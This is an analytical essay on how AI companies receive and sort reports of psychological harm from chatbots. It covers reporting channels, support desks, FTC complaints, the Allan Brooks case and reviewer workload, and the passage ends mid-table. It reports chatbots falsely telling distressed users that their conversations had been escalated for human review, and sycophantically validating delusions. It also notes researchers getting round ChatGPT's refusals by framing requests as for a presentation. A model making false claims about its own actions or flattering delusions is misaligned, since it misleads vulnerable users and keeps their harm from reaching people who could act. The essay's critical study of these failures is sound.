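The table rests on less evidence than it appears to. Eom and colleagues didn't check their participants' accounts with the companies. The examples for items 4, 7 and 9 all come from one participant, whose AI companion had developed a sexual fetish that the participant couldn't get rid of. That participant was partly describing what happened to other people. Eom and colleagues also recruited only from Reddit communities for AI companionship, which probably left out many people who had quit after a bad experience.

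Item 1 also counts less against a company than it might seem to, because a company can only be expected to prevent harm that somebody knows how to prevent. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) links emotional harm to features such as sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter and agree) and design that prolongs conversations, but it finds little evidence so far that these features cause the harm across the population.

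Item 2 is blank because the obvious example would count the same harm twice. A chatbot that agrees that the neighbours are watching Martin's house makes his delusion seem normal, but that is the harm he is reporting. Items 1 and 3 carry some of the same risk of double counting. When the company's own product did the harm, the items from 4 onwards are a better guide to what the company's response added.

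### Can a customer be betrayed?

One could object that a chatbot user is a customer. As *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* explains, most firms make people accept terms of use before they use the chatbot, and this contract governs their rights. A customer who dislikes the product can cancel and switch to a competitor, but an abused child can't leave, and betrayal blindness makes sense only for someone who has to stay. Some companion users do behave like ordinary customers. Eom and colleagues found that those less attached to a platform talked about switching if something went wrong.

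The point about membership is fairly easy to answer, because Smith and Freyd's example of dependence without trust is someone who needs the courts to get divorced, and nobody is a member of a court. The point about leaving is harder to answer, but students can transfer and employees can resign, and if that ruled out betrayal, it would rule out most of the cases researchers have studied. So the better test is how much a person would lose by leaving, and whether leaving would do them any good.

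For some users, the loss is emotional. Dufour notes that betrayal trauma theory draws partly on attachment theory, which stresses the importance of secure relationships to emotional health. One participant in Eom and colleagues' study said of her emotional dependence on ChatGPT, "I am not blind." Another described losing a model as having a companion "ripped out of my arms". A clinical psychologist told Fortune (2026) that the most attached users of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model OpenAI retired, might grieve as they would for a friend, though healthy people would probably be fine. Psychiatric Times (2026) reported that after Character.AI restricted its companion chatbots for under-18s, young users wrote in forums about "losing the only 'person' who listens".

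However, these people are attached to a character, and they may not trust the company that runs it. A participant in Eom and colleagues' study compared a companion to a fairy-tale demon that promises to help with everything, and advised against giving it your real name. Viewers can also be heartbroken when a television series ends, even though the studio hasn't betrayed them. Attachment counts as dependence on the company mainly because the company can alter or withdraw the character at any time. Eom and colleagues argue that this dependence is also the business model, since subscribers pay to keep the relationship going.

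Users who leave also lose their stored history, so someone who has confided in a companion for years would have to start again elsewhere. One participant said he would take the loss of his companion "pretty bitterly" and look for another platform. Switching appealed more to people who thought they could keep their conversations, so a company could make its users less dependent by letting them export everything. But a transcript may not be enough to bring the character back. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that an OpenAI developer said GPT-4o's personality can't be reproduced.

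The best reply to the objection is that the company controls both the evidence and the remedy. It has the full logs, knows which version of the model was running, and is the only one that can change it. One participant in Qiwei and colleagues' study needed a lawyer, several lawsuits and almost seven weeks to find out from Instagram who had been sending people her photos. Martin has copies of his worst exchanges, but he can't find out whether the chatbot has done the same to other people, and cancelling his subscription won't help him find out.

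On its own, this argument would apply to too many companies. A carmaker also holds the design records, and only it can redesign the brakes, yet we wouldn't normally say that it betrayed everyone whose brakes failed. A reasonable limit is to count dependence only when someone needs a specific thing for their own safety or recovery and can't realistically get it elsewhere. This would exclude most drivers, who can get what they need from a mechanic, a doctor or an insurer.

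### Four test cases

Suppose someone uses a free chatbot a few times a month, mostly for recipes, and one evening it produces a string of insults about her weight. She complains and hears nothing. She could switch to one of many other chatbots without losing any history, and she needs nothing from the company. This is poor service, and possibly careless design, but hardly betrayal. Yet even infrequent users can depend on a chatbot. A person who opens the same one for the first time during a suicidal crisis may depend on it a great deal for one night.

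A subscriber who has had the same companion for three years is the clearest case of dependence. Such people aren't rare. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) reports that Character.ai, XiaoIce and Replika each have millions of active users, and Eom and colleagues' participants had used their companions for four months to five years. If a subscriber's companion becomes cruel and the company dismisses her complaint, the theory applies to her about as well as it does to an employee.

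Her dependence doesn't oblige the company to keep the companion exactly as it is. In 2023 Replika cut back its chatbots' erotic role-play. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) describes the cutback as a response to chatbots sexually harassing users. Eom and colleagues cite the same change as a cause of grief among users who had built relationships around the feature. No decision would have suited both groups, but the company could still treat either group's complaints well or badly.

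A parent who has never used the product has no trust in the company to lose. The closest research is on child protection. Rosenthal, Christl and colleagues (2025), in *Applying an Institutional Betrayal Lens to Caregiver Perceptions of Child Maltreatment Investigations*, interviewed 32 caregivers, who depended on the child protection system to keep a child safe. The caregivers described being shut out of the process, blamed, or promised steps that were never taken, but also gave examples of the opposite.

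Those caregivers were dealing with an official investigation, while a parent can often take the phone away. A parent therefore depends less on a chatbot company while the child is at home and willing to talk, but much more if the child has died and the company holds the only record of what the chatbot told the child. Some bereaved parents go to court, like the mother in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, who alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death.

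The classmate shown in the sexual fake is the hardest case. She needs the company behind the image generator to stop it from making more pictures of her, and perhaps to help identify who made the first one. She depends on social media platforms to deal with copies posted there. Her dependence on the generator company is narrow, and it began only when somebody made the picture. So the company could betray her by ignoring her report, but it is a stretch to say it already betrayed her by failing to prevent the image.

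Freyd's account of institutional betrayal requires a reasonable expectation of protection, which a stranger to the company may not have had. A law can create that expectation, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act does for people who report intimate images to the platforms it covers.

### Negligence without betrayal

*Negligence* is usually a better word than *betrayal* for harm to people with no earlier tie to the company. Voinea and colleagues base their account of moral responsibility on a duty to avoid acts and omissions that a reasonably prudent person could foresee contributing to harm. This duty doesn't depend on trust or earlier contact between the two sides.

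Voinea and colleagues compare chatbot companies with novelists and game developers. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, people reported a rise in suicides among young men, but Goethe couldn't watch his readers or rewrite the copies they had bought. A chatbot company can monitor conversations and update its product, so it can foresee and prevent more harm. Voinea and colleagues accept that some harms are unforeseeable and that monitoring tools handle sarcasm and context poorly.

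A lawsuit from November 2026 shows how negligence can differ from betrayal. James Gates of North Carolina alleges that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan to kill him. OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with the police, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*. Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026) reports that the suit also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and lists nine causes of action. If the allegations are true, OpenAI may well have been negligent towards Gates. But he wasn't relying on the company when his wife allegedly made her plans, so calling it a betrayal would add little.

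A company can also betray someone without having been negligent. It might release a model with a fault nobody could have foreseen, then tell the first person who reports it that they imagined it.

Reports also affect what a company can foresee. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that in March 2025 Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The senders seem to have been delighted, so these were barely complaints. But once a company has received enough messages like that, it is harder to call the next case unforeseeable.

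### When the product did the harm

When a chatbot itself harms a user, there may be no other user to blame. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) draws on 185 reports of this kind. Institutional betrayal theory doesn't require an individual culprit, and Adams-Clark and Freyd had already applied it to universities' own decisions during the pandemic. But a company is likely to handle a complaint differently when there is no other user to blame.

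A platform can agree that a stranger abused someone without admitting much fault. If Martin's company agrees with him, it admits that its product harmed a customer, and his lawyer could quote the admission. The company therefore has a stronger motive than a platform to deny the harm or say as little as possible. It also can't as easily claim that it merely passed on what someone else wrote. *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that AI companies undermine this defence when they shape their chatbots' voices.

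AI companies can blame the user more easily because a chatbot's output depends partly on what the user types. Voinea and colleagues describe users as co-creators of the fiction, and some people deliberately steer a chatbot into bad behaviour. A developer who replies that the user must have prompted the behaviour will sometimes be right, but a company that has the logs can check before saying so.

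The remedy is different too. A platform can delete a photo and ban whoever posted it, but an AI company can't simply delete a chatbot's tendency to agree with delusions, and retraining the model affects everyone who uses it. Martin would have no easy way to tell whether the company had fixed the problem.

A chatbot can also generate an apology. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes a user named Small, who went to a beach to meet the soulmate ChatGPT had promised her, but nobody came. When she asked what had happened, ChatGPT dropped its Solara persona and gave her a generic apology for having misled her. It soon resumed the persona and told her that her soulmate wasn't ready. Small may well have felt betrayed, but an apology generated in a chat isn't a response from OpenAI, and the exchange could have happened without anyone at the company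 knowing about it.

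## Making a report: buttons, support desks and chatbots that claim to file complaints

ChatGPT apologized to Small in the chat, but to tell anyone at OpenAI what had happened, she would have had to find a button, a form or an email address and explain it all again. Making it hard to report is item 4 on the betrayal checklist and a common complaint about online platforms. For AI products, the evidence consists of the companies' own help pages, a small test by campaigners, one well-documented case and some complaints to a US regulator.

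### Buttons and forms

A ChatGPT user can press the thumbs-down button under a message, select "Safety or Legal concern" and follow the prompts, according to an OpenAI help page. Users can also fill in OpenAI's *Report Content* web form or contact its support desk. Anyone can report a chat shared through a public link, even without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*

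Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* lists several reporting channels, including an email address for safety issues, a report button on shared chats and a form that the public can use. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* describes a thumbs-down button, a "Report a problem" box and a separate option for legal issues.

The table compares the main channels for these three assistants in 2026. It leaves out Grok, Meta AI, and companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika, whose users may depend on the company most. A dash means no information.

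| Channel | What the reporter supplies | Category for psychological harm | Open without an account | Case number or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT thumbs-down | A reason, then answers to prompts | "Safety or Legal concern" | – | – |
| ChatGPT shared-link report | A reason and a description | "Harmful or offensive" | Yes | – |
| OpenAI web form | Links, if any; why the content is illegal, if it is | Self-harm; eating disorders | – | Receipt promised; content owner hears of any action |
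| OpenAI support | Account email, description, times, screenshots | None listed | – | Some cases have numbers |
| Claude safety email | Enough detail to reproduce the problem | None (free text) | Yes | None promised |
| Claude content form | – | – | Yes | None promised |
| Gemini thumbs-down | A reason and an optional comment | "Offensive / Unsafe" | – | – |
| Gemini "Report a problem" | A description and an optional screenshot | None (free text) | No | – |

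The thumbs-down button attaches a complaint to one message. That suits a user who has just received instructions for something dangerous, but Martin's trouble built up over four months, and perhaps no single reply about the neighbours would alarm a stranger. He could press the button fifty times, or pick the worst message and hope that somebody reads the rest. (Companies also use these ratings as training data, so a press of the button may never reach a person as a complaint.)

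Anthropic's request for enough detail to reproduce the problem raises a similar difficulty. Engineers need something they can reproduce, ideally a short prompt that reliably makes Claude misbehave. But nobody can easily reproduce four months of conversation, particularly if the chatbot also drew on memories of earlier chats. It would be simpler for Martin to let the company read the conversations it already has.

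OpenAI's web form for reporting content that may break its policies or the law seems designed for a different kind of harm. OpenAI promises to tell the "content owner" about any action it takes. This makes sense on a social network, where one person reports what another has posted and the platform decides between them. When ChatGPT wrote the content in a private chat with the person who is now complaining, it isn't clear who the content owner would be.

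Asking which rule the content broke can also lead reviewers to overlook harm caused by content that broke none. OpenAI closes a report without further action when reviewers find no breach of the law or its terms, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. Agreeing with a man that his neighbours are watching him isn't illegal, and terms of use mostly govern the user's behaviour, so a reviewer could follow the procedure faithfully and still close Martin's report.

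People who never used the product have fewer options. Martin's sister can't use the report button in his account unless he gives her access. The classmate shown in the sexual fake can use Anthropic's public form, or report a shared ChatGPT link if there is one. If someone made the picture in a private chat and sent it to others by phone, there would be no such link. She could still fill in OpenAI's form, which asks for web addresses only "where available", but she might have little information to include.

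Anthropic explicitly invites users to write in if its safety mechanisms cause them problems, but OpenAI's route for such complaints is harder to find. In *Just trying to help report errors*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's community forum, the user Toddd wanted to report an error message. Toddd was advised to use the support chat and explain why the block looked like a false positive, and one respondent conceded that the process was "more confusing than it should be".

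Anthropic also says it may stop processing reports from people who often send manifestly unfounded ones, though it promises to warn them first. Any company needs some defence against spam, but a person in the middle of a delusion might well send many reports that look unfounded, and a user who has read the policy might hesitate to send a second report. One of Qiwei and colleagues' participants withheld details from Reddit after Discord had banned her for reporting.

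### Support desks

Many people will skip the forms and write to support, as Martin did. OpenAI's *How can I contact support?* explains that a virtual assistant answers first and that a human agent may join if the assistant can't resolve the issue. OpenAI asks people for their account email, the time of the problem, the steps that led to it and screenshots. It also tells them to leave out personal or sensitive data.

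This advice is sensible for someone with a broken file upload, but almost all of Martin's evidence is sensitive data, because he needs to show what he confided to the chatbot and how it answered.

OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* names the same AI chat as the company's single point of contact for European users under the EU's law on online platforms. OpenAI also gives them a telephone number, but *AI phone support* lists it as the toll-free number for the United States and Canada. An AI answers the calls, and OpenAI may use recordings of them to train its models. Someone harmed by a chatbot may therefore have to describe the harm to another one before reaching a person.

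Some users reach only the AI. In November 2026, people on OpenAI's community forum started threads about support tickets that closed automatically when they replied, and about long troubleshooting without confirmation that their case had been escalated. Several other threads were about locked accounts or unauthorised purchases. People usually post there because support has already failed them, so the threads don't show how often it fails.

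*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the advocacy group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), describes a test of OpenAI's web form. Researchers set up an account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin. In September 2025 they held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating disorders. They sometimes got round its reluctance by saying the answer was for a presentation. The next day they sent OpenAI 20 separate reports on the most harmful replies, which included fictional suicide notes and very low-calorie diets.

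OpenAI answered one of the 20 reports after seven days and sent no acknowledgement of the other 19 within two weeks. Its reply didn't identify the report, address the harmful content or offer a next step. OpenAI now promises at least an acknowledgement to people who use the form.

The test has limits. All 20 reports came from one account on one day, so OpenAI's software may have treated them as duplicates and sent one reply to all of them. OpenAI could also have acted on some reports without telling anyone. The company could defend either more easily internally than to the girl the researchers were impersonating, who would have known only that she had written 20 times about suicide and eating disorders and received one vague reply.

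OpenAI's promises also vary by country. In *The Australian Online Safety Act*, OpenAI tells Australians that if they report harmful content, "we will investigate". It has a separate form for Australians who think it is breaking that law, and it aims to review those complaints within ten business days. British users have a form for complaints under the UK's Online Safety Act. Both forms are for complaints about whether OpenAI is obeying the law, so a user who wants help with what a chatbot did to them could easily use one by mistake.

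Users will find it hard to learn who is responsible for a report once it arrives. For *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Susan Aaronson and Michael Moreno searched the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI (the developer of Grok) and DeepSeek in December 2025. None of the four named anyone, from staff to board level, as accountable for responsible AI, or listed anyone with the power to respond to users' concerns. Their technical documents also said little about how the companies protect individual users.

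A company that doesn't name who handles complaints isn't necessarily neglecting them. Many large companies don't publish this information, and a team with clear authority would do just as well as a named individual. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that AI developers do respond to users' concerns by changing how they train their models. Their main evidence is that newer models gave more specific answers than older ones about matters such as self-harm. But the companies could have made those changes because of lawsuits, regulators or their own testing rather than user reports.

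### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a Canadian who founded a recruiting business, made the best-documented attempt to report psychological harm to an AI company. One of the two main accounts is *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), for which Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed more than a million words of Brooks's conversations with Brooks's permission. The other is his lawyers' version in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, which they filed against OpenAI and Sam Altman in California in December 2025.

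According to the lawyers, Brooks was 48 and had no history of mental illness when he asked ChatGPT to explain pi in May 2025. The conversation led to a supposed new theory of mathematics, which ChatGPT named "chronoarithmics". ChatGPT told him that the theory could crack the encryption that protects payments and encouraged him to warn the authorities, so he contacted the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police. The lawyers allege that he spent over 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days and asked it for a reality check more than 50 times. He stopped believing in the discoveries after describing them to Gemini, which put the chance that they were true close to zero.

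Brooks then told ChatGPT that the conversation needed to go to OpenAI immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" and that OpenAI would take it seriously.

He was sceptical and asked whether this was true. ChatGPT answered that his distress automatically triggered a "critical internal system-level moderation flag", and that it had also triggered the flag manually. When he asked for the status a few hours later, ChatGPT told him that multiple critical flags had been submitted and that the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident". In the lawyers' version, ChatGPT also listed the types of harm, including psychological harm and "false technical validation", and promised that OpenAI's safety teams would review the session manually.

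ChatGPT could do none of this. OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email that ChatGPT can't send a conversation for human review and can't see whether the company's software has flagged one. The software may still have flagged the conversation automatically.

Brooks next wrote to OpenAI's support desk to "formally report a deeply troubling experience". He said ChatGPT had told him that the fate of the world was in his hands and had encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield. He offered full transcripts and said he feared for others who might not get away in time. After exchanging messages with an automated screener, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and managing what it remembered about him.

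Brooks wrote again that this was "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked for the trust and safety or legal team. The second reply explained that chatbots can hallucinate and suggested that he press thumbs-down on bad answers. He tried a third time, with files full of excerpts, and according to Adler, OpenAI still didn't engage with the details.

His lawyers say that a support agent eventually responded properly. They quote the agent as writing that OpenAI understood the gravity of the situation, which showed "a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". Their account of his report ends with that reply and does not cover what OpenAI did next.

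Adler treats the message about names and memories as a personal response from OpenAI, while the lawyers say Brooks got only automated responses until the agent wrote. Brooks couldn't easily have told whether a person wrote it. If a person did write that first reply, they either hadn't read his message or had no better answer to send.

Most of the facts about the reporting are fairly secure. Adler worked from transcripts and published images of OpenAI's emails, and OpenAI confirmed the central point about what ChatGPT can't do. The agent's admission comes from the lawyers' quotation, which OpenAI could check against its own records. The lawyers' larger claims, that ChatGPT caused Brooks's delusions and that OpenAI knowingly released a dangerous product, remain allegations. Fortune (2025) reported that when Brooks and others first sued, OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking"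 and said it was reviewing the filings.

The lawyers also overstate two points. They write that OpenAI confirmed that *users* can't trigger a human review through ChatGPT, and cite Adler, but Adler wrote only that ChatGPT itself can't trigger one. Users do have a reporting button, whatever happens after they press it. The lawyers then treat ChatGPT's long apology to Brooks, which listed his skipped meals and his calls to national security agencies, as a sign that OpenAI was aware of what he was going through. That argument is hard to reconcile with their own complaint that ChatGPT's messages about alerting OpenAI were false.

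Adler's own test is better evidence that OpenAI could have noticed. He ran ChatGPT's messages to Brooks through safety classifiers (programs that label text) from OpenAI. In one conversation with more than 200 messages from ChatGPT, the classifiers marked 83% of them as over-validating Brooks, 86% as showing unwavering agreement and 91% as affirming that he was unique. The rates varied between conversations. Adler ran the test afterwards, so it shows that OpenAI had tools that could spot the problem, but not that it was running them on Brooks's chats in May 2025.

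Brooks's experience matches items 4 and 5 on the checklist, a difficult process and an inadequate response. It's less obvious that he depended on OpenAI in the way the theory requires. He no longer believed the delusion when he wrote in, and he was asking the company mainly to protect other people. Trust is the stronger basis for calling this a betrayal, since he was a paying subscriber who had relied on the product's answers for weeks. Nobody measured how much the replies to his report added to his distress, which was already severe before he wrote.

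### False claims to have filed a report

Brooks wasn't the only person to receive such a false promise. In a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), reprinted in Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, a chronically ill user in Pennsylvania describes spending three days in April 2025 writing with ChatGPT. When the user asked it to compile and save the work, ChatGPT replied that it had escalated the issue to human support, was contacting them every hour and had saved everything. It added that the user could rest because help was coming. No help came, and the files turned out to be mostly blank or rewritten. Adler mentions another distressed user who had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives before he died in a confrontation with police that April.

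Chatbots probably make these claims because a language model produces text that plausibly follows from what came before, and when an upset customer demands escalation, a plausible reply is that the complaint has been escalated. A tendency to please the user would make that reply more likely. The effect on the user can be the same as that of a deliberate lie, even though none of this requires an intention to deceive.

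People who believe a chatbot has filed their complaint may stop looking for a real channel. Brooks kept asking questions and eventually wrote to support. A more trusting or more unwell person might wait for a review that no one had scheduled, then take the silence as OpenAI's considered answer. On the checklist, this is closer to making it hard to report than to a cover-up, because nobody at OpenAI chose to tell Brooks anything false. The company's responsibility grows once it knows that its product makes false claims about filing reports, and OpenAI has known since at least the autumn of 2025, when it answered Adler's email.

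It is unclear whether the models of late 2026 still claim to file reports. In December 2025, Aaronson and Moreno asked several chatbots how they handle abusive or harmful input. Grok 4 answered that in severe cases it would disengage, log the exchange for review and possibly alert the platform. This may be true, but Aaronson and Moreno point out that chatbots aren't designed to provide verified information about their own systems. Two of OpenAI's models gave conflicting answers about company policy, with GPT-4o answering that OpenAI trains on conversations only if users opt in and GPT-5 that it may do so unless they opt out.

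Google warns in *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it carries out functions, and asks users who notice this to press thumbs-down. But the warning is on a help page, and a distressed person is more likely to believe the chatbot's message.

A company could easily test for this. Before releasing a model, staff could pose as a distressed user, ask it to report the conversation, and check whether it invents a process or gives a working link. Adler recommends running such checks regularly and giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of its features. A company could also build the missing function, so that the chatbot actually sends a report when it says it will.

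### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

Some people who couldn't reach a company turned to the FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law. News organisations have obtained several batches of their complaints through public records requests. Gizmodo received 93 about ChatGPT from roughly the year up to summer 2025. WIRED obtained 200 filed between January 2023 and August 2025. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes about 200 against AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The batches may overlap.

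In March 2025, a mother in Utah told the FTC that her son was having a delusional breakdown, and that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She hadn't tried to resolve this with OpenAI because she couldn't find a contact number.

In the complaints that FedScoop published, other users describe contacting the companies first. One says they sent OpenAI a formal complaint about ChatGPT manipulating users, and support attributed the behaviour to typical hallucinations, much as it did with Brooks. A customer in Taiwan, who blamed ChatGPT's instructions for wiping his storage drives, says OpenAI failed to provide human support. A Claude subscriber complained that Anthropic had ignored repeated messages, although that dispute was about usage limits.

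A user in Virginia had gone over 24 hours without sleep after ChatGPT described assassination threats against them. In their complaint to the FTC, they asked for an investigation, immediate contact from a human representative of OpenAI, a written acknowledgement that the incident had caused real harm, and compensation. They also asked that OpenAI treat their account "not as feedback-but as a formal harm report", a distinction users can't make with ChatGPT's own buttons.

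The FTC was unlikely to give these people what they wanted. According to FedScoop, the agency doesn't respond to each complaint. It puts them in a database shared by law enforcement agencies, and uses them to spot fraud trends and decide what to investigate. A spokesperson wouldn't say whether the complaints were part of any investigation into an AI company. The mother in Utah, who turned to the FTC when she couldn't reach the company, may therefore never have received a reply.

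Only some of the complainants say they couldn't reach the company, and one woman is unusual in giving this as her reason for not complaining to OpenAI. People also go to a regulator because they want their money back or want the company punished. Still, the complaints show that some users tried to get an answer from a human and believed they had failed.

These complaints can't show how common this is, or how often chatbots cause psychological harm. Neither Gizmodo nor FedScoop could verify them. Many are about charges, cancellations or usage limits, not harm from a chatbot's words. One person lost money to a fake hotel-review job on a website with "openai" in its address, and others confused crypto services with xAI. The number of complaints also isn't the number of people who complained, because at least one entry is a follow-up from someone who had never received a confirmation number for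 the first.

Probably far more people have a grievance than complain to the FTC about it. To appear in the data, someone has to decide that the chatbot did something wrong, know that the FTC takes such complaints, and be well enough to write one. A person who still believes what the chatbot told them won't decide that it did something wrong. Gizmodo reports that ChatGPT has about 700 million weekly users, so the 93 complaints about it amount to one for every 7.5 million users, but this ratio is not a rate of harm. News coverage can also raise or lower the number of complaints without any change in the product.

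Some of the complaints are also hard to interpret, for reasons connected with the harm. One from Washington state, about a user who had asked ChatGPT whether they were hallucinating, calls itself "admissible testimony from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT wrote at least part of it. A person in North Carolina accuses a company of stealing their "soulprint" to update ChatGPT, and ends by asking for help because they feel very alone. A reader can't tell from this complaint whether ChatGPT caused the belief, strengthened it or was merely its subject. Somebody sorting complaints quickly might discard it as incoherent, although the writer may need help more urgently than most other complainants.

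## Sorting reports: volume, automated flags and human reviewers

Whoever sorts a complaint like the "soulprint" one has to decide quickly whether it is nonsense, a privacy dispute or a sign that someone needs help. This sorting is called *triage*, which means ranking reports by urgency and deciding who, if anyone, reads them.

AI companies sort both user reports and automated flags, and people may never find out that software flagged them. Nearly everything OpenAI has published about triage is about flags. For user reports, the best evidence comes from social media, where companies have for much longer than AI companies paid people to sort them.

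### Queues and severity rules

A large platform usually puts a new report into a queue for its category, such as harassment or self-harm, and gives it a severity rating. Under a simple rule, reviewers might read reports of threats to someone's life within an hour, sexual images within a day, and rude or inaccurate replies when they have time. The first reviewer closes the easy cases and passes the difficult ones to a specialist, a lawyer or a manager.

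That first reader often works for an outside contractor. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) summarises earlier research on these workers, who typically review hundreds of posts a day for low pay. They have seconds to make each decision and must memorise complicated rules that keep changing. A few seconds may be enough to recognise a banned image, but not to read four months of Martin's chats.

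Martin's email could also be misrouted before anyone reads it. If the support desk sorts messages into billing, login problems and wrong answers, his will be filed under wrong answers, where the standard reply is a help page about the limitations of AI. This can happen without anyone deciding that his case is unimportant. The replies to Allan Brooks, about memory settings and then about hallucinations, look like the result of this kind of sorting, though that is only a guess.

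Ranking reports by severity can leave one kind of complaint permanently unread, even when a review team is only slightly too small. Suppose reviewers can handle 1,000 cases a day and 1,100 arrive. If they work in order of arrival, the backlog reaches 3,000 after a month and new reports wait three days. If they take the most severe cases first, they read the urgent ones the same day but never get to the 100 least severe each day. Those are likely to include reports of a slow-building delusion with no threat in it. Ranking by severity is still the better policy, since a suicide threat shouldn't wait behind a complaint about a rude reply.

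### Who reads flagged chats at OpenAI

OpenAI's software does the first round of sorting. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI*, its classifiers check text, images and audio in real time, and it uses tools from outside organisations to detect and report child sexual abuse material.

The next step depends on who is in danger. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that if the software detects someone planning to harm others, a small team trained in the company's usage policies reads the conversation and can ban the account. If someone expresses suicidal intent, OpenAI relies on the model, which it trains to direct the person to professional help, such as a crisis line. Neither case applies to Martin, who isn't suicidal and hasn't threatened the neighbours.

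Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when ChatGPT was drawing some users into delusions, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and, because the law required it, child exploitation material. They weren't yet searching for self-harm or psychological distress.

The team that reads the worst conversations seems to be badly overstretched. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" who read through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. Even at ten seconds a message, one person working 35 hours a week would need about a year and a half to read a million. Sarah, a former reader, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. That comparison fits flagged chats, which users haven't asked anyone to review, but not Martin's report, which he wanted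 someone to read.

OpenAI also pays people to read chats to improve ChatGPT's future replies, work that involves neither user reports nor safety flags. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that the company was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first but admits that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

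AI models also do some of the reading. OpenAI has described AI judges that look for misbehaviour by its models across millions of conversations, explain what went wrong, quote the evidence and assess the effect on the user. Users had explicitly described some of the faults in the chat, but seemed not to have noticed others. A tool like this might have picked up Brooks's demand that ChatGPT report itself. But OpenAI presents the judges as a way to find faults in the model, which is different from helping the person in the conversation.

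### Police and parents

Some flagged conversations go to the police. OpenAI's reviewers can involve them if there is an immediate risk of serious physical harm, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Over several days in June 2025, a user described gun violence scenarios to ChatGPT, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. Management decided against it. Months later the user became the prime suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

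People at OpenAI knew about the conversations and debated them, so a backlog can't explain this decision. If OpenAI made a mistake, it was in how it judged the risk or where it set the threshold for calling the police. Either mistake is much easier to see afterwards. Many people describe shootings to a chatbot because they are writing a thriller or are briefly furious, and a police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

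On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). That is a little over two a day. OpenAI gave no baseline for the figure (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) also notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown by outcome or place, no figure for an earlier quarter, and no count of banned accounts. The 200-plus referrals could therefore come from a team that reads a great deal and refers only the worst cases, or from one that reads very little. Readers also can't tell how many referrals began with an automated flag and how many with a worried person who wrote in.

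Waldvogel and De Vynck report in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* that AI companies' tips to the FBI have led to prosecutions and at least one conviction. A few successes can't show whether the threshold for referring users is right, because they leave out the people police visited for no good reason and the dangerous users nobody referred.

Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and it is working on alerts for temporary suspensions. The alerts don't always work. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report of failures in October. These alerts wouldn't help Martin's sister, who would have to write to the company herself.

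OpenAI also announced in October that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically, without a human reading it, if the user seems fixated on violence. OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. This saves reviewers' time, but the software will end some chats by mistake. Some of those users will complain, so part of the saved work will return as user reports.

### How many flags are right

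Even a good detector produces mostly false flags when its target is rare. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people.

A detector that catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would correctly flag 504,000 people each week. These error rates are hypothetical and don't come from OpenAI. The detector would also wrongly flag about 8 million people, because the other group is more than a thousand times larger. Only about 6% of its flags would be right.

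To estimate the number of reviewers needed, we also assume that each one spends five minutes on a flag and reads for 35 hours a week, which comes to 420 flags a week. The table shows the results for this detector and three alternatives. In the last row, a second AI model rereads every flagged conversation, keeping 90% of the correct flags and discarding 95% of the false ones.

| Detector (all rates assumed) | Correct flags per week | False flags per week | Share correct | Reviewers needed |
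|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 504,000 | 8.0 million | 6% | 20,200 |
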